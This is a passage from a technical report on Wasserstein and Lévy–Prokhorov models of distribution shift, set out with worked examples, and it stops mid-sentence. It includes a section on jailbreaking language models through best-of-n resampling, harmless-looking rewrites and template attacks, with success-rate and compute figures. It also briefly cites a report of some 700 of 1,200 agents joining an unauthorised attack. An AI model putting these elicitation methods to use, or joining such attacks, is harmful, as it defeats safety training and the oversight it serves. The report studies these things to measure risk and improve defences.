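A loan applicant's effort grows with the distance they move, but the effort of searching for a failure in a language model usually grows with the number of attempts. The model draws each output at random, so the same request can produce thousands of harmless answers and then a harmful one. Anyone who generates many outputs and keeps the one they like best can raise the failure rate without changing the request or the model.

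The earlier definitions still apply if outputs replace inputs. The reference distribution is then the distribution of a single output, and the failure region is the set of harmful outputs.

### Picking the best of 1,000 outputs

Suppose one output in 10,000 fails. An optimiser generates 1,000 independent outputs and keeps a failing one if there is one, or a random one otherwise. The chance that none of them fails is 0.9999^1000, or 90.5 per cent, so the failure rate rises from 0.01 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

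This procedure is a harmful use of best-of-n sampling, which developers often use to improve a model's answers. They generate n outputs, score each with a reward function and keep the highest-scoring one. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show that this returns output y with probability F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n, where F(y) is the chance that a single output scores no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. If all failing outputs count as one top-scoring outcome, F is 1 and F⁻ is 0.9999 for that outcome, so its probability is the same 9.5 per cent.

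Suppose every failing output lies at least 10 units from every harmless one. Selection has moved 9.51 per cent of the probability into the failure region, so the shift has a W1 of at least 0.95, a W2 of at least 3.08 and a W-infinity of at least 10. These bounds are exact if the distance is always 10. In that case, the worst-case failure rate at those radii is 9.5 per cent under W1 and W2, which matches the actual rate after selection, and 100 per cent under W-infinity. At any W-infinity radius below 10, the worst-case rate is 0.01 per cent.

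The agreement under W1 and W2 does not hold for other models. The table uses the same radii and varies only how often a single output fails.

| Failure rate of one output | Best of 1,000 | W1 or W2 worst case | W-infinity worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.5% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 10⁻² | 99.996% | 10.5% | 100% |

The Wasserstein predictions are wrong in a similar way when the distance to the failing outputs changes. If those outputs lay 100 units away instead of 10, selection would still produce a failure rate of 9.5 per cent, because the optimiser does not have to cross the gap. The predicted rate would be 0.96 per cent for the W1 ball of radius 0.95 and 0.11 per cent for the W2 ball of radius 3.08.

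### How much selection can multiply a probability

The best of n outputs can fail only if at least one of the n fails, so selecting the best multiplies the probability of failure by at most n. The same bound holds for the probability of any other set of outputs. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that, for continuous scores, selection makes an output at quantile u of the score exactly n × u^(n−1) times as likely. This factor is n at the top and, for n = 1,000, practically zero at the median.

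This limit concerns ratios of probabilities, which other measures capture better than a Wasserstein distance does. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the Rényi divergence of best-of-n sampling. At infinite order, this divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio, and the bound tends to log n. The more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio. Many papers had used log n − (n−1)/n as its exact value for best-of-n sampling, but Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. For n = 1,000 the bound is 5.91, but the KL divergence in the example is 0.56, regardless of how far away the failures are.

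A Wasserstein radius can describe selection very badly. In the system that fails when a standard normal variable reaches 5, an optimiser that keeps the largest of 1,000 draws raises the failure rate from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The mean rises from 0 to 3.24, within the limit of √(2 log n) = 3.72 that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives. Because selection only moves probability upwards, W1 equals the increase in the mean, 3.24. The worst-case failure rate in a W1 ball of that radius is 72 per cent, about 2,500 times the rate that selection produces.

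Selection also cannot produce an output the model would never generate. Similarly, the guarantees in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) depend on how well the original model already covers good answers. A Wasserstein adversary can reach outputs of probability zero, so a ball under the Pearson χ²-divergence models selection better in this respect.

Some researchers have proposed capping this ratio as a safety measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's design for a "quantilizer". This agent ranks its options and picks at random from the top fraction q, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. With q = 0.001 and failures ranked highest, the failure rate in the example would be 10 per cent.

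Training a model on a reward has no such cap at n. With a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model, the ideal result multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). If failing outputs earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, a failure rate of 0.01 per cent rises to 69 per cent at β = 0.1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that training may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the data behind the reward, where good predictions on the old data do not guarantee good predictions.

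### Repeating the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often repetition alone produces a failure. They put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five fairly small, safety-trained open models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. An automated judge marked each answer as harmful or not.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | After 10,000 samples |
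|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single attempt used the model's most likely word at each step, so it was not a random draw from the same distribution. Even so, a test with one answer per request would have missed most of the requests that can fail.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes the same failure probability p for every request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets p vary between requests according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The share of requests that have failed after n attempts is then roughly 1 − C × n^(−α), where C depends on both parameters. When α is small, many requests almost never fail, so the share rises slowly.

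Feng and colleagues run a simulation with α = 0.4 and β = 4, which give an average chance of success per attempt of 9.1 per cent. If every request had that chance, the attack would succeed on 99.99 per cent of requests within 100 attempts. If the chances vary between requests according to the beta distribution, it succeeds on 74 per cent within 100 attempts and 89 per cent within 1,000. In tests with real attacks, they used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

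The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated samples. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 unchanged requests. Automated judges found at least one harmful answer for between 50 and 100 per cent of the requests, depending on the judge, while manual inspection found one for about 42 per cent. A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers would, after 100 samples, report a failure for 63 per cent of requests that never produce a harmful answer.

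### Attackers who choose what to submit

So far the attacker has accepted the request as given. The W-infinity model similarly assumes that the attacker may alter every input but cannot change how often each kind arrives. Under this assumption, the worst-case failure rate in the postcode example was 3 per cent.

An attacker who picks the envelope needs only one image within the radius and can submit it every time, succeeding 100 per cent of the time. An attacker who must choose from 100 random envelopes will still find a suitable one 95 per cent of the time. The W-infinity rate understates both success rates, because neither attacker has to follow the reference frequencies. An engineer could enlarge the ball to include these attacks, but the radius would then depend on the distances between envelopes, which don't affect the attacker's effort.

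The choice of wording can matter more than the number of attempts. Angell and colleagues asked a second language model to rewrite each of 309 requests 25 times, keeping the meaning and not trying to defeat the safety training. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19 per cent with the worst rewrite. An attacker who kept the original wording would need about 230,000 attempts for the same chance of success.

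The lower figure is an importance-sampling estimate, based on draws from a version of the model that Angell and colleagues had steered towards harmful answers. Ten thousand ordinary samples could not confirm a probability that small. The high figures are more reliable, because ordinary sampling from the worst rewrites quickly produced harmful answers.

The same estimates can predict the worst of many requests. If a share s of requests have a failure probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n random requests exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)^n. Angell and colleagues estimated s from 30 per cent of their 7,725 rewrites and predicted the remainder well. An attacker who searches deliberately does not draw requests at random, so the formula may underestimate the chance that they find one above the threshold.

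### Rephrasings that local training misses

Rewording also defeats a common form of adversarial training. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a list of numbers, its embedding. The training method changes these numbers to make a harmful answer as likely as possible, then trains the model to refuse anyway. If the changes have a fixed maximum size, this is training against a W-infinity ball around the training prompts.

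In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial training covers the neighbourhood of each training prompt but uses too few prompts. They cite earlier findings that a model may refuse a request but comply when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense.

To remedy this, Hu and colleagues start from a harmful response and sample prompts that would naturally lead to it. They use a diffusion language model, which can sample such prompts because it learns prompts and responses jointly. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 most effective, and then applied the usual alterations to the embeddings of those prompts. The table gives the share of 100 harmful behaviours that each attack elicited from Llama3-8B.

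| Training | Gradient-based search | Sampled natural prompts | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding changes only | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| Embedding changes and optimised text (MixAT) | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Sampled prompts only | 20% | 23% | 88% |
| Sampled prompts and embedding changes | 8% | 32% | 36% |

Training on embedding changes nearly stopped the gradient-based search but hardly reduced the success of the natural prompts. Training on sampled prompts alone had the opposite weakness, since another attack that makes many random changes to the text still succeeded 88 per cent of the time. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the combined method reduced success under any attack to 18 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the next best defence.

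The experiment gives limited evidence about the size of the ball, because Hu and colleagues set the radius to infinity and limited only the number of search steps. The natural prompts were therefore outside what the search reached, not outside a fixed distance. The table has no results for prompts that were translated or put in the past tense. Its strongest attack samples prompts by the same method as the new training, which probably favours the new defence. The defended Llama model answered 46 per cent of harmless requests, down from 66 per cent before, although training on embedding changes alone caused the same drop.

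The quality of the prompts mattered more than their number. In a separate comparison, training on one effective prompt per behaviour stopped 46 per cent of natural-prompt attacks, while training on 16 ineffective ones stopped 39 per cent. Hu and colleagues also prove that the error in the estimated risk is at most 2M times the average total variation distance between the true and sampled prompts, where M is the largest possible loss. Total variation gives a missing translation no more weight than an equally common one-word change.

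### Compute as a budget

A count of attempts does not reflect how much compute each one uses. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead add up the arithmetic operations in an attack, including those of any helper model and of the judge. They tested ten models on 200 harmful behaviours, with up to ten queries each. For two Qwen2.5 models, the table gives the average compute per behaviour, in trillions of operations, at which half of the attacks had succeeded.

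| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Success on the larger model after ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search | 20.0 | 399.7 | 73% |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 94% |

Attacking the larger model takes 20 times as much effort with gradient-based search but less than three times as much with templates. An attacker can choose the easiest method, so the protection from the model's size is closer to the lower figure.

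The greedy rule for order 1 applies to compute as it does to money, with the distance from a request to failure replaced by the compute needed to make that request fail. If each random attempt uses compute c and produces a failure with probability p, finding a failure takes c/p compute on average, so rare failures take a lot of compute to find even when they are a short distance away.

In one safety-trained model, the compute needed for half of the template attacks to succeed varied about fivefold between categories of harm. Suppose an attacker has 2,000 units of compute and knows that 100 requests each need 10 units to make the model fail and another 100 each need 50. The attacker uses 1,000 units on the first group and the other 1,000 on 20 requests from the second, so the model fails on 60 per cent of all requests. If the limit were instead 10 units per request, the model would fail only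 on the first group, which is 50 per cent.

More compute does not always lead to more failures. When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised an attack on a small open model and used it against a larger one, the success rate levelled off at 15 per cent. They did not test attackers who adapt to a particular defence, so real attacks may need less compute than they report.

### Distance between two texts

For images, the experiments measured distance by the change in pixel values. Text has no equally obvious ground cost. Adding "do not" to the start of "Transfer the money today" reverses its meaning, while translating it into German changes every word but keeps the meaning. The translation is the larger change when measured by edited tokens and the smaller one when measured by meaning. Embedding distance can give either ranking, depending on the embedding model.

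The choice of order depends on how the distance between two requests is measured. Suppose every request has ten words and an attacker translates 1 per cent of them. If distance is the number of edited words and no other requests are nearby, the shift is 0.1 under W1, 1 under W2 and 10 under W-infinity. If distance is the difference in meaning, the shift is zero under all three. If the attacker instead inserts "not" into every request, the shift in edited words is at most 1 under every order, but the change in meaning may be large. A W-infinity ball of radius 1 in edited words therefore allows an attacker to reverse the meaning of every request but not to translate even one.

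Switching between two standard measures of embedding distance can change the order of a Wasserstein constraint. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine distance is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance, so a W1 limit of 0.02 on cosine distance is the same constraint as a W2 limit of 0.2 on Euclidean distance. Asking which order suits embeddings therefore makes sense only for a specified distance.

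If the ground cost is zero for rewrites with the same meaning, the attacker can use all the rewrites of Angell and colleagues even at radius zero. Every request with a failing rewrite is then at distance zero from failure, and the worst-case failure rate at radius zero is the same under every order. This ground cost models an attacker who can reword freely, but it does not account for the time needed to find a rewrite that fails.

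No study seems to have reported W1, W2 and W-infinity for the same optimised agent, although the literature is large and one may exist. The closest is Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, who train models with a penalty based on a smoothed order-1 distance. (*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper with a similar title, places its ball around possible reward functions, so its radius does not measure a shift in outputs.)

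Na and colleagues compare next-token probabilities before and after training, with embedding distance as the ground cost. If the original model would answer "cat", a shift to "kitten" counts as smaller than a shift to "table". The KL divergence does not capture this difference. During training, their penalty had a correlation of 0.917 with the KL penalty. They rescaled both penalties to run from 0 to 1, so the figures do not give a radius. The distance also compares only next tokens, so it does not show how far whole answers moved.

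It is therefore unclear whether optimisation typically moves a few outputs far or most of them together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined one unauthorised attack. This suggests that a large share of optimising agents can move together, though METR did not measure distance.

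## Populations that drift gradually

Inputs can also shift when nobody is attacking or optimising anything. Sensors age, road conditions change, and the neural signals that reach a brain-machine interface can change within a day. Collecting new labels after every change is often impractical. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies an alternative in which a classifier labels each new batch of data itself and then retrains on those labels. The paper's theory suggests that this works well when consecutive batches are close under W-infinity.

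### Portraits and rotating digits

Their first test is to classify yearbook photographs of American high-school seniors by gender. The data are 2,000 labelled photographs from 1905 to 1935, the next 14,000 photographs, up to 1969, without labels, and 2,000 test photographs from 1969 to 1973. A network trained only on the labelled photographs is 98 per cent accurate on others from the same years, but 75 per cent accurate on the newest.

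The second test uses handwritten digits from MNIST. The labelled images are rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, the test images by 55 to 60 degrees, and the unlabelled images by the angles in between. Each image appears at only one angle, so the method cannot track the same image across angles.

In gradual self-training, the classifier labels each new batch in turn, discards the tenth of the images it is least confident about, and retrains on the rest. The table compares its accuracy on the final images with that of three alternatives.

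| Method | Portraits | Rotating digits |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Self-training on the final images only | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images at once | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Gradual self-training, in order | 83.8% | 87.9% |

The last two methods both use the intermediate images. For the digits, nearly all of the gain comes from using them in order.

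### Why the largest movement matters

The theory covers linear classifiers with two classes. The goal of training is a boundary between the classes that lies at least a distance m, the margin, from every example. If training achieves this and every example then moves by less than m, the old classifier still labels all the new data correctly. Retraining on those labels restores the margin, so the classifier can follow a total drift many times larger than m.

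Kumar and colleagues give an example with a margin of 1. One class starts at the point (1, 1) and the other at (−1, −1), and the classifier uses only the second coordinate. At each step, each class's second coordinate moves 2/3 towards the other class's side. After one step the classes are at (1, 1/3) and (−1, −1/3), and the classifier is still right about both. After two steps it is wrong about both, and self-training on the final data reinforces its mistakes. If it retrains after the first step, it has to rely mostly on the first coordinate to keep a margin of 1, and it then classifies the final data correctly.

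The size of each step is the larger of two W-infinity distances, one for each class, between the class's distributions before and after the step. If the distance were computed on the overall distribution instead, the two classes could swap places and the distance would be zero, even though every previously correct prediction would now be wrong.

Limiting movement across the population as a whole, as W1 and W2 do, gives a weaker guarantee than limiting how far each example can move, as W∞ does. If every example is exactly 1 from the decision boundary, a step of radius 0.1 can still move 10 per cent of them across it under W1 and 1 per cent under W2. The classifier would then retrain on the wrong labels it gives those examples.

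In practice, some examples lie inside the margin from the start. The theory accounts for them with the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified example and falls linearly to 0 at a distance m on the correct side. In this report's notation, the loss is max(0, 1 − d(x)/m). Only examples with d(x) ≤ ε can cross the boundary in a step of size ε. Each has a loss of at least 1 − ε/m, so their share is at most the average loss divided by 1 − ε/m. This is the W-infinity formula for the worst-case failure rate, with an upper bound in place of the exact probability.

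### How errors build up

The main theorem makes four assumptions. Within each class, every step is smaller than m under W-infinity. At each stage some linear classifier, not necessarily the same one, has an average ramp loss of at most α*. The proportions of the two classes stay fixed, and the mean squared length of the inputs is at most B². With n unlabelled examples, the following bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

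new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ε/m) × old loss + α* + (4B/m + √(2 log(2/δ)))/√n.

The factor of 2 arises because the wrong labels enter the proof twice. They limit how well any classifier can fit the new labels, and they mean that a classifier can fit the new labels well and still get some true labels wrong.

Repeating the argument over T steps gives

final loss ≤ (2/(1 − ε/m))^(T+1) × (initial loss + a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√n).

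If each step is half the margin, the factor is 4. With unlimited data, an initial loss of 1 per cent then gives a bound of 64 per cent after two steps and more than 100 per cent after three. Even for very small steps the factor is at least 2, so the bound is uninformative after six steps.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the failure rate can grow exponentially. In their construction, 1 per cent of examples might start out mislabelled, just on the wrong side of the boundary. When the classifier retrains on its own labels, these examples hold the boundary in place while others cross it, each in two steps that are both shorter than the margin. The number that crosses can double each time, and the failure rate reaches 32.5 per cent after 12 steps. The failure rate stays at zero if the first classifier makes no mistakes and leaves a full margin, and the classes remain separable.

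The classifiers in the experiments did much better than the bound guarantees. In one version, the same 2,000 digits were rotated by 3 degrees at each step, and after 20 steps the classifier was still 93.1 per cent accurate. The bound multiplies the initial loss by at least 2²¹, or about two million. It also applies only to linear classifiers, whereas these experiments used neural networks.

The theory was more useful as a guide to training. A classifier retrained on its own labels can fit them perfectly without changing, unless something forces it to restore its margin. Regularization does this by restricting the classifier. In a separate comparison, removing regularization lowered accuracy from 82.6 to 76.5 per cent on the portraits and from 83.8 to 45.8 per cent on the digits, and more data did not close the gap.

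A small W-infinity distance is sufficient for these guarantees but not necessary. In a second theorem, each class has a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, and unlimited unlabelled data are available. If the first classifier is nearly optimal and the class means move slowly enough, gradual self-training ends with the optimal classifier. This holds even if the spread changes between steps, which makes the W-infinity distance infinite.

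### A bound for every order

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replace the exponential bound with one that holds at every order from 1 upwards. They object that a few outliers can make W-infinity unbounded while W1 and W2 stay small. (In their own theory the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, so no input can move further than 2, but an outlier can still push W-infinity close to that limit.)

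Their proof needs two smoothness assumptions. The classifier's score may change by at most R per unit of distance between inputs, and the loss by at most k per unit of change in the score or the label. For any transport plan, the change in average loss is then at most a constant times the average movement. Choosing the best plan turns that average into W1, and W1 is never larger than W_p, so

change in average loss ≤ k√(R² + 1) × W_p.

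Because this change is added to the old loss instead of multiplying it, errors accumulate much more slowly. Let Δ be the average W_p distance between consecutive stages, so that TΔ is the total length of the path. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the final loss is at most

initial loss + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT).

More steps add sampling error through the T/√n term but also supply more data, so an intermediate number should work best. In experiments on four data sets, including rotating digits and portraits, the error fell and then rose as the number of steps increased.

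Like the retraining theorem for loan applicants, this bound does not transfer directly to a failure rate, because a failure rate can jump. If every input lies 0.001 from failure and moves that far towards it, the distance is 0.001 under all three orders, but the failure rate rises from 0 to 100 per cent. No fixed multiple of the distance can bound the rise in failure rate in every such case.

The ramp loss bounds the failure rate indirectly, since it is never below the failure indicator and its slope is at most 1/m. For a fixed classifier and fixed labels, if the population shifts by at most ε in W1, the new failure rate is at most the average ramp loss before the shift plus ε/m. This is the upper bound from the duality theorem at order 1, with λ = 1/m.

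The additive bound also doesn't explain why retraining helps. The same inequality limits the original classifier's loss on the final data to its initial loss plus a constant times the direct distance between the initial and final populations. By the triangle inequality, this distance is no greater than the total distance through the intermediate stages, so the guarantee without retraining is no worse than the guarantee with it. Kumar and colleagues' theory does distinguish retraining from leaving the classifier alone, because in their example the classifier fails on every input if it isn't retrained.

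Another experiment in the same paper shows why the order of the Wasserstein distance matters. At each of 20 steps, 5 per cent of the upright images were replaced with images rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Gradual self-training reached only 33.5 per cent accuracy, about the same as self-training on the final images alone. Each step covers exactly a twentieth of the W1 distance from start to finish, so no path is shorter under W1. A bound based on W1 path length is therefore at least as favourable for this drift as for the gradual rotation of the digits, where accuracy was 87.9 per cent.

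W2 and W-infinity do distinguish the two drifts. If every rotated image were a distance D from every upright one, the path of replacements would be D long under W1, 4.5D under W2 and 20D under W-infinity.

*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the path-length result to generate missing stages. It matches examples from consecutive known stages by optimal transport, then places artificial examples at equal intervals between each matched pair. This divides each pair's distance equally among the steps, so it also reduces the W-infinity distance of each step. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows* (Sagawa and Hino, 2022) also addresses missing stages, using a reversible neural network that learns a continuous change between the known ones. The paper argues that ordinary gradual self-training fails when the available stages are few and far apart.

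### A sliding sensor and a new group

Suppose an ageing sensor adds 0.1 to every reading. In a second system, a fraction f = 1 per cent of the inputs start to come from a new group at a distance D = 10 from all the others, so the Wasserstein distance of order p is f^(1/p) × D. The table gives the Wasserstein distance for each whole drift, and for one stage if the drift happens in ten equal stages.

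| | Slide, all at once | Slide, one stage | New group, all at once | New group, one stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| W2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.32 |
| W-infinity | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 10 |

W1 is the same for both drifts. Under W-infinity, the slide fits within a radius of 0.1, while the new group needs a radius of 10. A classifier with a margin of 1 can keep up with the slide, even over years, as long as it is retrained before the readings have moved by 1. Slower change does not help with the new group, because each new member is still 10 away from the old inputs.

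The new group adds few failures while it stays at 1 per cent of the inputs, but it becomes a serious problem for self-training if it keeps growing, as the rotated digits did. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, likewise contrast small variations in sensor readings with changes in a population's demographics, and use a combined budget that allows for both.

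### Reading the order from samples

An engineer with samples from before and after a drift can compare the three distances. If the samples are the same size and consist of single numbers, such as sensor readings, the engineer sorts each sample and pairs the values in order, smallest with smallest. W1 is the average gap within the pairs, W2 the root-mean-square gap and W-infinity the largest gap.

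If a share f of the inputs moved a distance D to places far from all others, the Wasserstein distance of order p is f^(1/p) × D, so f = (W1/W2)² and D = W2²/W1. For the slide, W1 and W2 are both 0.1, so f = 100 per cent and D = 0.1. For the new group, W1 = 0.1 and W2 = 1, so f = 1 per cent and D = 10.

One bad reading can make this calculation wrong. Suppose 10,000 readings shift by 0.1 and one of them also jumps by 1,000 because of a fault. W1 rises only to about 0.2, but W2 rises to about 10 and W-infinity to about 1,000. Applying the formulas would then give the false result that 0.04 per cent of the readings had moved by 500.

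An estimate of W-infinity from a sample can also be too small. If one input in 10,000 belongs to a distant new group, a sample of 1,000 misses the group 90 per cent of the time. The estimate then leaves out the movement that determines the true value.

*Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2021) studies one remedy, distances that leave out a small share of the data. But an engineer who leaves out 1 per cent of the inputs as faults would also lose a real new group of that size. Telling faults from a new group requires knowing where the readings came from.

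Estimation is harder in higher dimensions under every order. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that, for data of high dimension d, the W1 distance between a sample of size n and the distribution it was drawn from shrinks as n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many samples. Images have far more than ten pixels, though their effective dimension is usually much lower than their pixel count.

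For well-behaved distributions, the W-infinity distance between a sample and its source shrinks almost as fast as W1 as the sample grows. *Finite-sample bounds for regularized optimal transport* (2026) cites a rate of (log n / n)^(1/d) above two dimensions, which differs from the W1 rate only by a logarithmic factor. But such rates depend on the shape of the distribution, and gaps in it can prevent convergence. Suppose half of all inputs lie in each of two clusters a distance G apart. In a sample of 1,000, the split is typically off by one or two percentage points. Correcting it requires moving some probability across the gap, so for a sample of any size, W-infinity is at least G unless the split is exactly even. The same error adds only about 0.01G to W1.

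Measuring W-infinity within each class removes gaps between classes, but it requires labels, which gradual adaptation lacks after the first stage. He and colleagues face a similar problem because their path length depends on both inputs and labels. They assume that some set of features has the same relation to the labels at every stage, then measure distances between features alone. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) makes the same assumption and uses W1 and W2.

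### Distances measured on real shifts

Recent studies measure Wasserstein distances on real data, but the distance between two populations does not show how individuals moved. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (2025) compares time-series readings taken one to six hours apart and identifies what drives the distance between them. The earlier and later readings come from separate periods, so the method cannot determine which earlier reading became which later one. Engineers who monitor a changing population usually have the same limitation.

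*ChronoCulture* (2026) measures how far cultural attitudes moved between older and newer surveys, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was at most 0.03 in about a quarter of the 10,360 comparisons, between 0.03 and 0.10 in just over half, and 0.20 or more in about 4 per cent. These distances do not show whether many people changed their minds slightly or a few changed them completely.

A measured distance may also be only weakly related to failures. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested two pretrained forecasting models on nine shifts in road traffic, such as the change from weekdays to weekends. In seven of the nine, the models did as well as before or better. In one data set, the shift to weekends had the lowest W1 of three shifts but raised the forecast error by up to 29 per cent.

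They attribute the mismatch to how both models standardize recent readings by their mean and spread before forecasting. If every reading rises by b, the forecast also rises by b and the error stays the same, however large b is, even though W1 equals b. The sensor's slide of 0.1 therefore brings these models no closer to failure. With a ground cost based on standardized readings, the Wasserstein distance for this shift would be zero at every order.

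Bishi and colleagues also cite a study that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and the loss of such models across different data sets. They themselves studied shifts within a single deployment and mostly found no positive relationship between W1 and the increase in error.

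## Shifts in which most inputs move a little and a few move far

A sensor's readings can drift by 0.1 while 1 per cent of its inputs start to come from a new group at a distance of 10. A W-infinity ball needs a radius of about 10 to include this shift, which would let an adversary move every input that far. A W1 ball of radius 0.2 includes the shift, but it also lets an adversary move 20 per cent of the inputs by 1. The Lévy–Prokhorov budget has a separate parameter for each part of the shift. Every input may move by up to R, and a fraction ρ may move any distance. For the sensor, R is 0.1 and ρ is 1 per cent.

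### The failure rate under a two-part budget

The Lévy–Prokhorov ball around a reference distribution contains every distribution that some transport plan can reach while moving at most a fraction ρ of the mass further than R. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that an adversary can reach every such distribution in two steps. The adversary first shifts the reference distribution by a W-infinity distance of at most R, then moves up to a fraction ρ of the resulting mass anywhere, which is a total variation step. The ball reduces to the W-infinity ball when ρ = 0 and to the total variation ball when R = 0.

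To find the worst-case failure rate, take any plan within the budget. An input that ends in the failure region either moved by R at most, in which case it started within R of the region, or it moved further, and at most a fraction ρ did so. The failure rate is therefore at most P(d(x) ≤ R) + ρ. The adversary attains this by moving every input within R to the nearest point where the system fails, then moving a fraction ρ of all inputs there from among the rest. If less than ρ is left, everything fails. Hence

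worst-case failure rate = the smaller of 1 and P(d(x) ≤ R) + ρ.

The formula assumes that every input can reach the failure region. If the ground cost prevents some inputs from reaching it, as it did for loan applicants who really qualify, the adversary has to take the fraction ρ from the other inputs.

An outlier at 5,000 now counts the same as one at 5, so an attacker cannot inflate the measured budget by sending extreme values. But the term ρ does not depend on the distance to the failure region, so increasing that distance cannot bring the Lévy–Prokhorov rate below ρ, whereas under a finite order, doubling it reduces the floor (ε/D)^p.

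The loan applicants with unequal budgets fit this model closely. In the case where 1 per cent had a budget of 0.5 and the rest 0.1, only those in the small group who start between 0.2 and 0.6 move further than 0.1, so R is 0.1 and ρ is 0.4 per cent. The table compares the worst-case rates at radii measured from these movements, at the original threshold and after the bank raises it to 0.85.

| Threshold | True failure rate | Lévy–Prokhorov | W1 | W2 | W-infinity |
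|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10.4% | 10.4% | 11.1% | 13.1% | 50% |
| 0.85 | 0.35% | 0.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 35% |

The Lévy–Prokhorov prediction remains close after the change because both of its numbers describe the applicants: most still move no further than 0.1, and the share willing to go further is still 0.4 per cent. The pooled budgets again let the adversary combine small movements into larger ones.

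### From a pooled budget to a two-part budget

A pooled budget also limits how much mass can move far, which gives a simple bound on the failure rate at any finite order. As in the rare-failure example, a plan within a W_p radius of ε can move at most a share (ε/R)^p of the mass further than R, because a larger share would exceed the whole budget (Markov's inequality). The W_p ball therefore lies inside the Lévy–Prokhorov ball with the same R and ρ = (ε/R)^p, and

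worst-case failure rate under W_p ≤ P(d(x) ≤ R) + (ε/R)^p for every R above zero.

For the ten inputs at distances 1 to 10, with ε = 1, order 2 and R = 3, the bound is 30 per cent plus 1/9, or 41.1 per cent. The exact worst case is 25.6 per cent. Much of the excess comes from the third input, which lies exactly 3 from failure. An R just below 3 excludes that input and lowers the bound to about 31.1 per cent, the lowest that any R gives. At order 1, the lowest bound is about 53.3 per cent and the exact rate is 40 per cent. At order 4, the lowest bound is about 16.3 per cent and the exact rate is 15.6 per cent.

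The remaining excess arises because the bound does not count movements within R towards the adversary's limit. The duality formula with λ = 1/R^p does count them, and at R = 3 it gives exactly 25.6 per cent. But it requires the distance to failure for every input within R of failure. The simpler bound requires only checking whether each input can fail within R, which is often all that is practical for an engineer. When failures are rare, the simpler bound is only moderately less accurate. For the standard normal input that fails at 5, with ε = 0.1, the best choice of R gives 4.6 per cent under W1 and 0.37 per cent under W2, compared with exact rates of 3.6 and 0.27 per cent.

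If the input space is unbounded and ρ is positive, a few inputs can move arbitrarily far, so no finite-order Wasserstein ball contains the Lévy–Prokhorov ball.

### Prediction sets with a stated rate of success

Aolaritei and colleagues apply the two-part budget to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible answers meant to contain the true one at a stated rate, such as 90 per cent. A score measures how badly each candidate answer fits the input. The method scores the true answers in a calibration sample, takes roughly the 90th percentile of those scores as a threshold, and includes every candidate that scores no higher.

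A failure here is a true answer whose score exceeds the threshold q, so an answer with score s is at a distance q − s from failure. Suppose the allowed failure rate is α, and both parts of the budget apply to the scores. The formula for the worst case then gives the threshold directly:

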